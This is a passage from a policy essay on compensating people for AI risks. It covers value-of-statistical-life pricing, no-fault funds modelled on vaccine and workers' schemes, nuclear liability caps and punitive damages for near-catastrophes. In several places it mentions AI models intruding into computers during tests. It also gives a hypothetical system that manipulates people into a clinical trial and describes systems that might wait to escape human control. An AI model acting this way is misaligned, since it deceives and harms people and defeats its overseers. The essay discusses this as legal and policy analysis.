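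For small risks, the three prices are the same. At 1% the constant price is fairly close, but at the levels that some AI researchers and executives have mentioned it is badly wrong. The most she would pay to escape a risk levels off just below $2 million, because she cannot pay more than she has. The payment she would need to accept the risk keeps rising, because money loses its value to her faster than the danger grows. A developer that based compensation on willingness to pay would therefore pay far too little for a large risk.

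Economists who study catastrophes mostly estimate how much people would pay to avoid them. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, calculate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction from AI. That calculation assumes extra money loses its value fairly slowly. If it loses value faster, the planner would either not build the AI or give up almost everything to avoid the risk. Neither figure measures how much people would have to be paid to agree to the risk.

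The wage studies also describe an unusual group because, as Kniesner and Viscusi explain, the most dangerous companies hire the workers who mind danger least. The studies measure the pay that persuaded these workers to take the jobs. Most people turned those jobs down, and many of them would have wanted much more. A payment to the whole population would also have to satisfy them and the people who would not accept at any price.

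A dangerous job also often supports a family, and a miner may accept the risk because his children will be better off even if he dies. An AI catastrophe could kill his children too, and then they would not benefit from the money. And if the government raised the $44 trillion from taxpayers, Americans would mostly be compensating themselves.

### Cheaper lives in poorer countries

The calculation becomes worse outside the United States. Few poor countries have good wage studies, so economists usually adjust an American value for income. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates the average value of a statistical life at $6.4 million in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones. Imposing a 1% risk of death would then cost $64,000 per person in high-income countries and $1,070 in low-income ones.

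Part of the gap depends on how the estimates adjust for income. US agencies typically assume that when income changes by 1%, the value of a statistical life changes by about 0.5%. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, argue that this assumption seems to give nonsensical results for much poorer people. Suppose an American earns $80,000 and would pay $1,300, or 1.6% of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Under the same assumption, a farmer who earns $800 would pay $130, which is 16% of her income and probably more than she could spare. Viscusi and Masterman therefore use a stronger adjustment. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, add that economists know less about what people in poorer countries would pay.

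Even an accurate figure would depend on how much money the farmer has as well as how much she wants to live. That may be appropriate when her own government is deciding whether to spend her taxes on clean water or safer roads, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. It is much harder to defend when a foreign company uses the figure to decide what it owes her, because the poorest people would then be the cheapest to endanger. The asbestos plants on the Mexican border raised the same problem.

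Paying everyone the American price would avoid this insult, but $130,000 for each of eight billion people comes to about $1,040 trillion, roughly nine times what the world produces in a year. Although nobody could pay that much, the sum gives a rough idea of how large the benefits of AI would have to be before a developer could seriously claim to have compensated everyone for a 1% risk.

### Free chatbots and AI dividends

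A developer might answer that it already pays people in kind, by giving them useful services for little or no money. Suppose a free chatbot is worth $500 a year to an American user. At $13 million per statistical life, $500 would compensate the user for an annual risk of death of 1 in 26,000, about the same as the risk in the average American job. Compensation for a 1% risk over ten years would be $13,000 a year.

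Users may also already give something in return for the service, such as a subscription fee, their data or time spent watching advertisements. Only the value they get beyond that could count as compensation for the risk. People who do not use the service get nothing from it directly, and those who dislike it would be compensated with something they never wanted.

Medical benefits are a better form of payment in kind. If AI led to treatments that reduced a woman's risk of death by more than AI increased it, nobody would need to put a dollar value on her life to see that she had gained. As with Hansson's rule, though, a healthy child would gain much less than someone already ill.

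Cash dividends could reach people who never use AI. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed a fund that would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to every American adult. He estimated that after about a decade, each adult could receive $13,500 a year. Ten such payments would total $135,000, which happens to be close to the price of a 1% risk.

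Treating the fund as payment for that risk would still be a mistake. Altman meant it to share the wealth from AI as the technology replaced people's labour, and the same dollar cannot both make up for a lost wage and pay for a risk of death. The first large payments would arrive years after the exposure began, and only if AI had made the companies very valuable. Children and people abroad bear the risk too, but they would get nothing directly.

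Another proposal from researchers, the Windfall Clause of 2020, could include the rest of the world. AI companies would promise in advance to give away a share of their profits if these ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. A binding promise has some value to people today, before any money arrives. But it pays out only if the company does well. This matters less for a risk of death, since people who died could not use the money anyway, but it is a serious defect for lesser harms, because someone who lost her job or savings to a failed AI project might receive nothing.

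A public fund could instead spend the money on making AI safer. In Jones's main example, where there is a 1% chance of extinction and spending could eliminate at most half of it, the best policy is to devote 15.8% of national output to reducing the risk over ten years. The average across many versions of the model is more than 8%, although he finds that spending nothing is best if the risk is low and safety research achieves little. These figures count only people already alive. Safety spending would protect the farmer as much as an American shareholder, which no national dividend would do. But the farmer would still not have been paid for the remaining risk or asked whether she accepted it.

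## No-fault compensation funds

AI will still injure some people however much a society spends on safety, and those people will need money. The usual way to get it is to sue whoever caused the injury. Lawsuits work fairly well after a car crash, but badly when a technology causes hidden or delayed harm to many people. The main alternative is no-fault compensation, which pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

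### Why injured people lose in court

Shrader-Frechette explains in *Risk and Rationality* why people harmed by toxic chemicals rarely win damages. Many never learn what harmed them. Those who find out face a company that knows much more about the chemical than they do, and a lawsuit may cost more than a court would award. If a product does $5,000 of harm to each of 10,000 people, and suing would cost each of them $20,000, the company can do $50 million of harm without paying for any of it.

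Proving what caused the harm is often the hardest part of a claim for compensation. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 people get a certain cancer, and exposure to a chemical raises the number to 150. The chemical then causes a third of the cancers among exposed people, but nobody can tell which third. A court that asks whether the chemical more likely than not caused a particular patient's cancer will answer no in all 150 cases, although the chemical caused 50 of them.

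People harmed by AI have similar problems. A rejected job applicant may not know that a model read the application. The developer holds the test results and often the records of its model's actions, as Anthropic did after the intrusions. When a teenager who talked to a chatbot every day dies by suicide, the company can blame illness, school or family.

### Shrader-Frechette's fund

Shrader-Frechette would begin by making lawsuits easier to win. Her main example is a California case about DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The plaintiff could not tell which company had made the pills her mother took. The court held each major manufacturer liable for damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills. Shrader-Frechette also describes a model law by the legal scholar Jeffrey Trauberman. If someone with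 a certain disease had been exposed to enough of a certain substance for long enough, the law would presume that the substance was the cause, and the person would not have to prove it.

Even then, some victims could not identify who had harmed them, and some companies could not pay. She therefore proposes a fund as a second source of compensation. Industries that create environmental hazards would pay into it through "degree-of-hazard taxes", which rise with the harm an industry causes, and the public would contribute too. An injured person could claim from the fund or sue the company. People could also claim for having been put at risk. She leaves the details of the fund to lawyers and economists.

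She wants companies to be liable for all the damage they cause, without the legal limits that protect nuclear operators. Critics object that this would stop new technologies. She answers that the government could insure the essential ones, and that if no private insurer will cover a technology, perhaps taxpayers shouldn't either. She also suggests that inventors could test risky products on volunteers who have signed releases. This suits a drug better than a frontier model, which may endanger people who never volunteered.

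### How existing schemes work

Governments have run no-fault schemes for over a century. The table compares five of them.

| Scheme | Who pays | What a claimant must show | Limits on payment | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers' compensation | Employers, usually through insurance | The injury arose from work | Typically two-thirds of wages, up to a maximum, and nothing for pain | Generally none against the employer |
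| US vaccine injury programme | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax | A listed injury within a listed time, or proof of cause | $250,000 for pain and suffering, $250,000 for a death | Limited, and only after a claim to the programme |
| US countermeasures programme | The federal government | Strong evidence of direct causation | Medical costs, lost income and a death benefit, but nothing for pain | Only for wilful misconduct |
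| New Zealand's accident scheme | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | An accident caused the injury | 80% of earnings, up to a maximum | None for ordinary damages |
| COVAX vaccine fund | Donors, through a charge on each dose | The vaccine probably caused a lasting injury or death | A lump sum tied to national income | Given up on accepting payment |

Workers' compensation is the oldest no-fault scheme. Germany introduced it in 1884, and American states followed from 1911. Workers gave up most lawsuits against their employers in return for smaller but more certain payments, which now total roughly $60 billion a year in the United States. The scheme works well for sudden injuries, such as a fall from a ladder, but badly for diseases that develop slowly. Shrader-Frechette reports that fewer than two workers a year typically received awards for occupational cancer in Colorado,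 though epidemiologists thought many times that number deserved them. Mariner concludes in *Compensation for Research Injuries* that a scheme limited to injuries with a particular cause cannot avoid disputes about what caused them.

New Zealand avoids many of these disputes by covering almost any accident, whoever caused it and wherever it happened. Since 1974 everyone in the country, including tourists, has been able to claim. The scheme accepts about two million claims a year and pays out several billion New Zealand dollars. But it must still separate accidents from illness, so someone who cannot walk after a fall receives far more than someone who cannot walk after a stroke. It covers mental injury only in certain cases, such as after a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work. A person who became delusional after months of talking to a chatbot would therefore probably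 get nothing.

The COVAX fund has the widest international reach. COVAX distributed Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, and its fund covered people in 92 countries and territories, many with no scheme of their own. For a death, the fund pays 12 times the country's annual economic output per person, so a family in a country with an output of $800 per person would receive $9,600. This formula can be criticized on the same grounds as international figures for the value of a statistical life, because families in the poorest countries receive the least. But without the fund, many of these families would have had no realistic claim against anyone.

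### Two American vaccine programmes

The two American vaccine schemes are worth comparing because they cover similar products under different rules. Congress created the older one in 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market. An excise tax funds it, and special masters hear its claims (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). The tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. PolicyRisk (2026) puts the resulting trust fund at about $4.6 billion.

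An official table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. In other cases, HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, requires claimants to show that a listed vaccine caused the injury (HRSA 2026).

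By August 1, 2026, the programme had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid claimants about $5.02 billion, an average of $378,000 each, and lawyers another $650 million. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements compensate people without resolving every scientific dispute, but the number of awards is therefore not a count of vaccine injuries.

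A claim under the programme takes two to three years on average. In the 2025 financial year, lawyers received $64 million of the $207 million paid out, or 31%. Their fees do not reduce claimants' awards, because the programme pays lawyers separately, often even when a claim fails.

The countermeasures programme covers drugs and vaccines for public health emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines. Claimants have fared far worse under it. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims over Covid-19 products. The programme had decided 7,407 of these, found 109 eligible and paid 60. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (Rohde, 2026) puts the total paid at $7.4 million, including a recent death benefit of $370,376.

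### What made claims succeed

The obvious explanation for this difference is that the countermeasures programme has no list of presumed Covid-19 injuries. Claimants must instead produce "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of direct causation, which is difficult for a new vaccine. Of the Covid-19 claims decided on the evidence, only 7% qualified. The older programme compensated 74% of the claims filed from 2006 to 2024 that it has decided.

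But most of the refusals had simpler causes. About 40% of unsuccessful Covid-19 claimants had not supplied the medical records requested, and another 36% had missed the one-year deadline. The older programme allows three years for an injury. Only 20% failed because their evidence was weak or they had not suffered a covered injury. Some people with weak cases may have stopped sending documents, so these categories may overlap. Still, a list of injuries would not have helped someone who first heard of the programme 18 months after becoming ill. Unlike the countermeasures programme, the older one also pays for lawyers, who can keep track of records and deadlines.

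In the older programme, people won 86% of decided claims about flu vaccines and 25% of those about the HPV vaccine. Many flu claims involved shoulder injuries or a nerve disorder that were listed in the table, while many HPV claims involved conditions that were not. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of listing, because the dismissals include claims that people withdrew, in some cases to sue the manufacturer.

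The product is also easy to identify, because a clinic's records show which vaccine a patient received and when. Unlike the plaintiff in the DES case, claimants do not have to guess which manufacturer made it. A dedicated tax funds the payments, so they do not depend on Congress finding new money each year. The tax explains less of the difference between the two programmes, however, because the Covid-19 claimants were not refused for lack of funds.

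Whoever writes the list also has a lot of power. In January 2021, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule removing shoulder injuries from the table. HHS (2021) proposed cancelling the change two months later, under a new administration. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary, began a wider effort in October 2026 to document problems reported after vaccination.

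HHS also planned to propose in November 2026 a table of presumed injuries from Covid-19 products, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. On December 4, the proposal was not among the rules received since late July in the White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026). Such a table could correct an unfairness to people with recognised injuries. It could also do harm if officials added conditions without good evidence, because the public might mistake a legal presumption for a scientific finding.

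Even a scheme with a list can attract thousands of mistaken claims, because people may claim for conditions that are not on it. The vaccine programme dismissed 4,342 claims in the 2011 and 2012 financial years, far more than usual. Most came from parents who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, a theory the programme's court had rejected in a series of test cases. Mariner warns that people may attribute an unrelated illness to whatever a fund covers. An AI fund would face the same problem, since over a billion people use AI and many of them will become ill or lose money for reasons unrelated to it.

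### Which AI injuries a fund could list

The best candidates for a no-fault fund are harms that leave a record, follow soon after the AI system's action and have few other likely causes. The table below gives some possibilities.

| Harm | What could trigger the presumption | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a computer during a test | The developer's logs show that its model entered | Victims may not notice |
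| A self-driving vehicle injures a pedestrian | The vehicle's data show that it was driving itself | Another driver may be at fault |
| A user is poisoned after bad medical advice | The chat contains a wrong dose, and a hospital treats the user within days | The user may not have followed the advice |
| A child self-harms | A chatbot encouraged it shortly beforehand | Earlier illness or other causes |
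| A data worker develops a psychological illness | A diagnosis after a set number of hours labelling violent material | The employer may be a contractor abroad |

In each case the developer could try to rebut the presumption, as the US government can for vaccines. The fund would need the right to see the developer's logs, and it could treat unexplained missing logs as evidence for the claimant. Otherwise a developer could protect itself by keeping poor records. Users would also need to know that a claim could expose private conversations.

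Some harms would be very hard to list. If a company dismisses half its translators, the cause may be AI or a fall in sales, and unemployment insurance can help them without anyone having to determine the cause. A voter misled by thousands of AI-written posts has no single event to report. If a criminal clones a woman's voice to rob her parents, nobody may ever learn which model the criminal used.

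For cases like the cloned voice, a fund could charge companies according to market share, but sales would be a less reliable measure of harm than they were for DES. DES pills were chemically alike, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the harm. AI models differ more, and one voice model may block requests to imitate a stranger while another readily allows them. Charging by sales alone would make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones.

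A fund could also pay in proportion to the probability that the company caused the harm, an idea that Shrader-Frechette considers for the courts. In the cancer example, it would pay each of the 150 patients a third of their losses. The company's total bill would then match the losses from the 50 cancers it caused, but the people it harmed would receive only a third of their losses, and the other 100 would be paid for cancers they would have had anyway. That seems better than paying nobody, though it is hard to defend to a patient who needs the full cost of treatment.

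### Developers, deployers and users

A levy should fall mainly on whoever can reduce the harm. For an intrusion during testing, that is the developer. Deployers, the organisations that put models to use, should pay for risks such as a hospital using a model against its developer's instructions, because the hospital has more control over the result than the developer does. Users would contribute indirectly through higher prices. This is reasonable when the victims are outsiders, because people who benefit from a product would help compensate those it injures.

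The levy need not be large to cover ordinary injuries. Charging 75 cents a year for each of a billion users would raise $750 million, more than three times what the vaccine programme paid out in its 2025 financial year. Models that anyone can download are harder to charge for, since their developers may not know who uses them. A government could charge the companies that host these models, but it would collect nothing for models that people run on their own computers.

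Several proposals contain parts of a no-fault compensation scheme. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, supported by a fund for uninsured damage, and asked whether those who paid into a fund should have limited liability. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) includes no-fault systems among its options for medical AI.

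More recent proposals separate the levy from the compensation. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay around 3% of their revenue from each use of a model to the government, which would redistribute the money as AI displaced workers. This could be a way to collect a levy, but the charge would not depend on how dangerous the model was, or the payments on whether someone had been injured. A study for the European Parliament by the lawyer Andrea Bertolini, published that July, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both liability rules would give victims a better claim against a company, but they would not help if the company had no money.

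### The new European rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and would have required courts in some cases to presume that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

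The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still stands, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal data files, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

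That comes close to the presumption in a no-fault scheme, but the claimant still has to sue a particular company. The directive compensates individuals, not businesses, so it would not have helped most of the organisations in the intrusion cases. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models whose behaviour surprises even experts may often rely on that defence.

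The directive also allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for particular industries, preferably without public money, but does not require them to. These schemes would cover victims who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable, or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. European law would therefore support a country that wanted an AI fund paid for by AI companies, but people injured in a country without one would still depend on the company's ability to pay.

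### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI, which lets people talk to artificial companions, shows how quickly a company's ability to pay compensation can disappear. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. On October 12, 2026, it announced its bankruptcy after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced that the service will keep running.

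Suppose 20 families each had a valid claim worth $10 million. The whole $32 million would cover only 16% of what the company owed them, and they would probably get less because secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid first. Some families also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. People injured by a company without a rich partner would have nobody else to sue.

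An industry fund would not depend on the survival of any one member. At the vaccine programme's limit of $250,000 for a death, it could compensate all 20 families for $5 million. But in this example, if all the sale money went to the families, each would get $1.6 million, so a fund that replaced their claims could leave them worse off than the company's bankruptcy would. Shrader-Frechette's fund avoids this because it adds a source of payment and still lets people sue. It could pay a basic sum early and recover it from any later award.

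The fund would still have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to each death. It could do so without a trial lasting several years, but a small, quick payment might encourage a company to settle without changing its product.

### Whether a fund makes companies careless

Critics object that a fund weakens deterrence. If injured people claim from a common pool instead of suing, a careless developer no longer pays for the harm it does. The vaccine tax has this fault because the rate stays the same however many injuries a manufacturer's product causes. Vaccines are a special case, though, because regulators test them before sale and some rare injuries are unavoidable even with a perfectly made dose. No American law yet requires AI developers to get comparable approval.

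A levy that rises with the risk can restore much of the incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose two developers each have 100 million users, and each injury costs the fund $250,000. The careful developer causes 10 injuries a year and the careless one causes 100, so the fund needs $27.5 million a year. The careless developer could prevent 60 of its injuries by spending $10 million, which would save the fund $15 million. If the levy depended only on the number of users, the two developers would share that saving equally, and the careless one would spend $10 million to save $7.5 million. If each developer instead paid for the injuries it caused, the careless one would save the full $15 million and have a financial reason to prevent them.

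Suppose two developers have the same number of users, and the careless one could spend $10 million to prevent injuries that would cost the fund $15 million. Under a levy per user, each developer pays half of the fund's costs, so the careless developer would save only $7.5 million and would not spend the money. Under a levy based on each company's own injuries, the careless developer would save the full $15 million and would have a good reason to spend the $10 million.

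American workers' compensation gives some evidence that a no-fault scheme can improve safety. Insurers charge larger employers more if their workers have had more injuries, and the economists Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that death rates at work might be as much as a third higher without the scheme. Studies of no-fault car insurance conflict on whether it leads to more deaths. How closely premiums follow the risk may partly explain why the findings for the two schemes differ.

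Even a perfectly rated levy would be too low if it covered only the fund's payments. At $250,000 per death, a developer would pay about 2% of the $13 million at which economists value a statistical life. The government could charge more than the fund pays out and spend the rest on safety research. Past injuries are also a poor basis for rating a new model, which has no record, and they are almost useless for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The levy for these risks would have to depend on inspections of the model and the developer's safeguards, and companies would have a strong reason to influence the inspectors.

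For the same reason, an AI fund should not give developers the protection from lawsuits that vaccine manufacturers have. Congress granted that protection when companies were abandoning a product that public health depended on, whereas AI developers are not leaving the market. Mariner argues that even a scheme designed to protect medical researchers should leave them liable for negligence, because careless treatment is not an inherent risk of research and people cannot consent to it. A developer that leaves an internet connection open by mistake is in much the same position as the careless researcher.

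### Payment without permission

Mariner also separates agreeing to a risk from agreeing to bear its costs. A volunteer who accepts the physical dangers of an experiment may still have a claim to have the medical bills paid. So even people who had genuinely consented to AI risks could be entitled to compensation. But being able to claim compensation does not amount to consent, since a subsistence farmer who could claim from an AI fund would still have no power to refuse the risk.

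Shrader-Frechette thinks better compensation laws could encourage companies to disclose hazards, for example by reducing the total liability of those that warn people in time. But she does not offer her fund as a substitute for explicit consent, which would still require citizens to take part in negotiations. A published list of AI injuries could help citizens in these negotiations by showing which harms officials already recognise, though it would give them little information about harms that nobody has yet observed.

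People can consent collectively to a no-fault fund through their legislature. New Zealand's parliament replaced most of the right to sue over injuries with wider compensation, and a later parliament can change the terms. An AI company that created its own fund and asked users to waive lawsuits in its terms of service could not bind people who had never used its products. A national legislature could bind people at home, but it could not give up the claims of people abroad, who would need either a share in the fund or the right to sue.

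## Harms too large to compensate

An injured person can count on compensation only if she survives, whoever owes it has the money, and a court or fund still exists to order payment. These conditions usually hold after a nonfatal car crash, but none would hold after a large enough AI catastrophe. A developer that promises to pay for any harm its models cause could therefore keep that promise after a small disaster but not after the worst ones.

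### When the money runs out

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day in November 2026. At $13 million per statistical life, that equals:

$1.75 trillion ÷ $13 million ≈ 135,000 deaths

More people than that die worldwide on an ordinary day. The figure is also too high, because a company's shares would lose much of their value once its model had killed thousands of people. If Anthropic had kept all the roughly $81 billion investors paid in the offering, it could compensate for about 6,200 deaths with that money.

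The same money would cover more claims in court, but only because court awards leave out much of the loss. Keating (2003) explains in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that American law has never made a wrongdoer pay for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. The family can recover lost income and, in many states, something for the loss of the relationship. The rest, in Keating's words, "can be taken for free", so the law gives companies too little financial incentive to prevent the harm that people have most reason to fear.

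Bankruptcy further weakens the financial pressure on developers to reduce risk. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The public faces an expected loss of $100 billion. The developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. On financial grounds alone, it would not spend $2 billion to remove the danger.

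A government could pay much more than a company, but it would collect the money from taxpayers, many of whom would be victims of the same disaster. Nobody could sue over human extinction, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, or over a catastrophe that left no working legal system.

### How American law insures nuclear accidents

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it compares, because an accident in either could cost more than the industry could pay. In 1957 American insurers would cover only $60 million of liability per plant, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from larger claims. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

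The industry now provides the money in two layers:

1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million.

The United States has about 95 such reactors, so the two layers total roughly $16 billion, which is the limit on liability. That would cover about 1,250 deaths at $13 million each. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the damage is greater, but victims have no right to a particular sum. Congress extended the Act for 40 years in 2024.

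The system has advantages for victims. After an accident that regulators class as extraordinary, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The insurance also covers suppliers, which spares victims from working out which company made the faulty part. When the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Because all operators contribute to the second layer, each also has a financial interest in the others' safety.

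Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could also encourage companies to join a certification program, in which a federal body would certify developers who document their safety work thoroughly. Similarly, the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed details of their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team had advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, noted that a company could decline the protection and keep its specifications secret.

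Most of the advantages of the Price-Anderson Act do not depend on its liability cap. Insurance, a shared pool and payment without proof of fault would work just as well if the operator remained liable for everything above $16 billion. The cap adds reassurance for investors, but in Japan, where operators have unlimited liability, companies still built dozens of reactors. The operator of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 disaster alone, so the government had to finance the company and take control of it. But victims have since received more than 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

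### Shrader-Frechette against any cap

Shrader-Frechette opposes all such limits on liability in *Risk and Rationality*. A cap leaves victims to bear the rest of a loss that they neither caused nor accepted, and it gives companies less reason to prevent the largest accidents. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a technology is safe, because unlimited liability should cost a company very little if no accident happens. Defenders of a cap can reply that an operator may be confident in its reactor and still fail to convince a bank. That is a fair point about financing, but if lenders will not accept a small chance of ruin, it is hard to see why people living near the reactor should accept one.

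A better defence of the cap is that an unlimited claim may be worthless. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1978, when it upheld the Price-Anderson Act. Without the Act, victims of a huge accident might have had a claim only against a bankrupt utility, and the justices thought a guaranteed fund was a reasonable substitute. Shrader-Frechette can accept a guaranteed fund and still oppose the cap, since a law could require the fund and leave the company liable for any damage the fund doesn't cover.

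Her position does seem inconsistent in another respect. She writes that she is asking for full liability and not strict liability, yet she also wants companies to be liable without fault, which is what lawyers normally mean by strict liability. The most likely explanation is that she was mainly concerned with how much a company pays and gave less attention to when it pays. If she has to drop one of the two statements, it should be her rejection of strict liability, because a victim who must prove carelessness and can't will get nothing, even from a company with unlimited liability.

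### Paying for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil also wants strict liability for frontier developers. American law already applies it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities remain dangerous even when people are careful. Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether a driver who ran someone over was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model. Weil thinks this is inadequate when nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful systems safe and even best practices may not be enough.

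Even strict liability can't make a company pay in full for a disaster that would bankrupt it. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks before a disaster happens, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the harm and the uninsurable risk it had created.

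In one example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court can award them compensation. But neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more cautious system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Releasing the system therefore also created a risk of losing control of it.

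Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a related smaller harm. If the court awards punitive damages of $100 billion for the smaller harm, the developer's expected payment equals the public's expected loss:

Expected loss from the catastrophe: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Expected punitive damages: 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion

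The $100 billion can be understood as an expected loss. Suppose one in ten such models has a hidden flaw, every flawed model causes the smaller harm, and one in a hundred flawed models also causes the catastrophe. Once a model has caused the smaller harm, everyone knows it is flawed. The expected loss from a model known to be flawed is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.

A commentary published by LawAI similarly argues that developers should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. It says the best argument against strict liability is that it would slow innovation, but replies that developers would be paying only for the harm they cause. Weil adds that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the cost.

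That answer assumes that the developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose a medical model would do $30 billion of good and has an expected loss of $10 billion, but the developer can earn only $5 billion from it. Releasing the model would produce a net gain of $20 billion, yet a developer charged the full $10 billion would cancel it. Charging developers for every harm while paying them for only some of the benefits can therefore stop useful projects. This doesn't justify letting the developer ignore the risk, because a government that wanted the model could subsidise it.

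The punitive payment is also a poor form of compensation. It would make a few people involved in the lawsuit extremely rich because of a danger to everybody else, while a subsistence farmer exposed to the same danger would get nothing. A legislature could instead direct the money to a public fund or to safety research.

### Large awards, missing warnings and bad estimates

The less likely a warning event is, the larger the award has to be. The table keeps the example's catastrophe the same and varies only the chance of the smaller harm.

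| Chance of the smaller harm | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion |

At its November valuation, Anthropic could probably survive the first two awards. The third would take more than half its value, and the fourth would bankrupt any company. A small developer could not pay any of them. Awards for extinction risk are enormous even when the probability is tiny. Häggström's model, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, or $104 billion at $13 million per death. If a warning had a 10% chance of occurring, the damages would have to exceed $1 trillion to cover that expected loss.

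Weil acknowledges this limit. If there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten warnings per catastrophe, such damages may do little about the most extreme risks. If warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

Some dangerous systems may wait until they can escape control, without first causing a smaller harm that a court could punish. If half of the catastrophic risk came from such systems, the awards in the example would cover only the other half.

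The charge could also discourage developers from finding or reporting warnings. Anthropic found its first three intrusions only by searching its own records. A company that expected to pay $100 billion for each discovery would have a strong reason not to look. It might also train its models to avoid visible misbehaviour without removing the underlying fault. The law would have to require searches, protect employees who report problems and charge much more for incidents that a company conceals.

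The intrusions are also a good test of whether a court could set the award. They did limited damage, and the models did something their developers had not wanted, so a plaintiff could present them as warnings of something worse. Anthropic could answer that the models were only pursuing the exercises it had set them. The judge would then need a probability for a disaster that has never happened. With the forecasting tournaments' lowest and highest estimates, 0.01% and 0.35%, the award in the example would be $10 billion or $350 billion. Many of the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey would have asked for far more.

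American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court decided in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and in 2007 that juries may not use punitive awards to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the smaller harm cost $50 million, Weil's $100 billion would be 2,000 times the compensation, and almost all of it would relate to people outside the case. Congress or a state might avoid some of these difficulties by creating a separate charge payable to the government.

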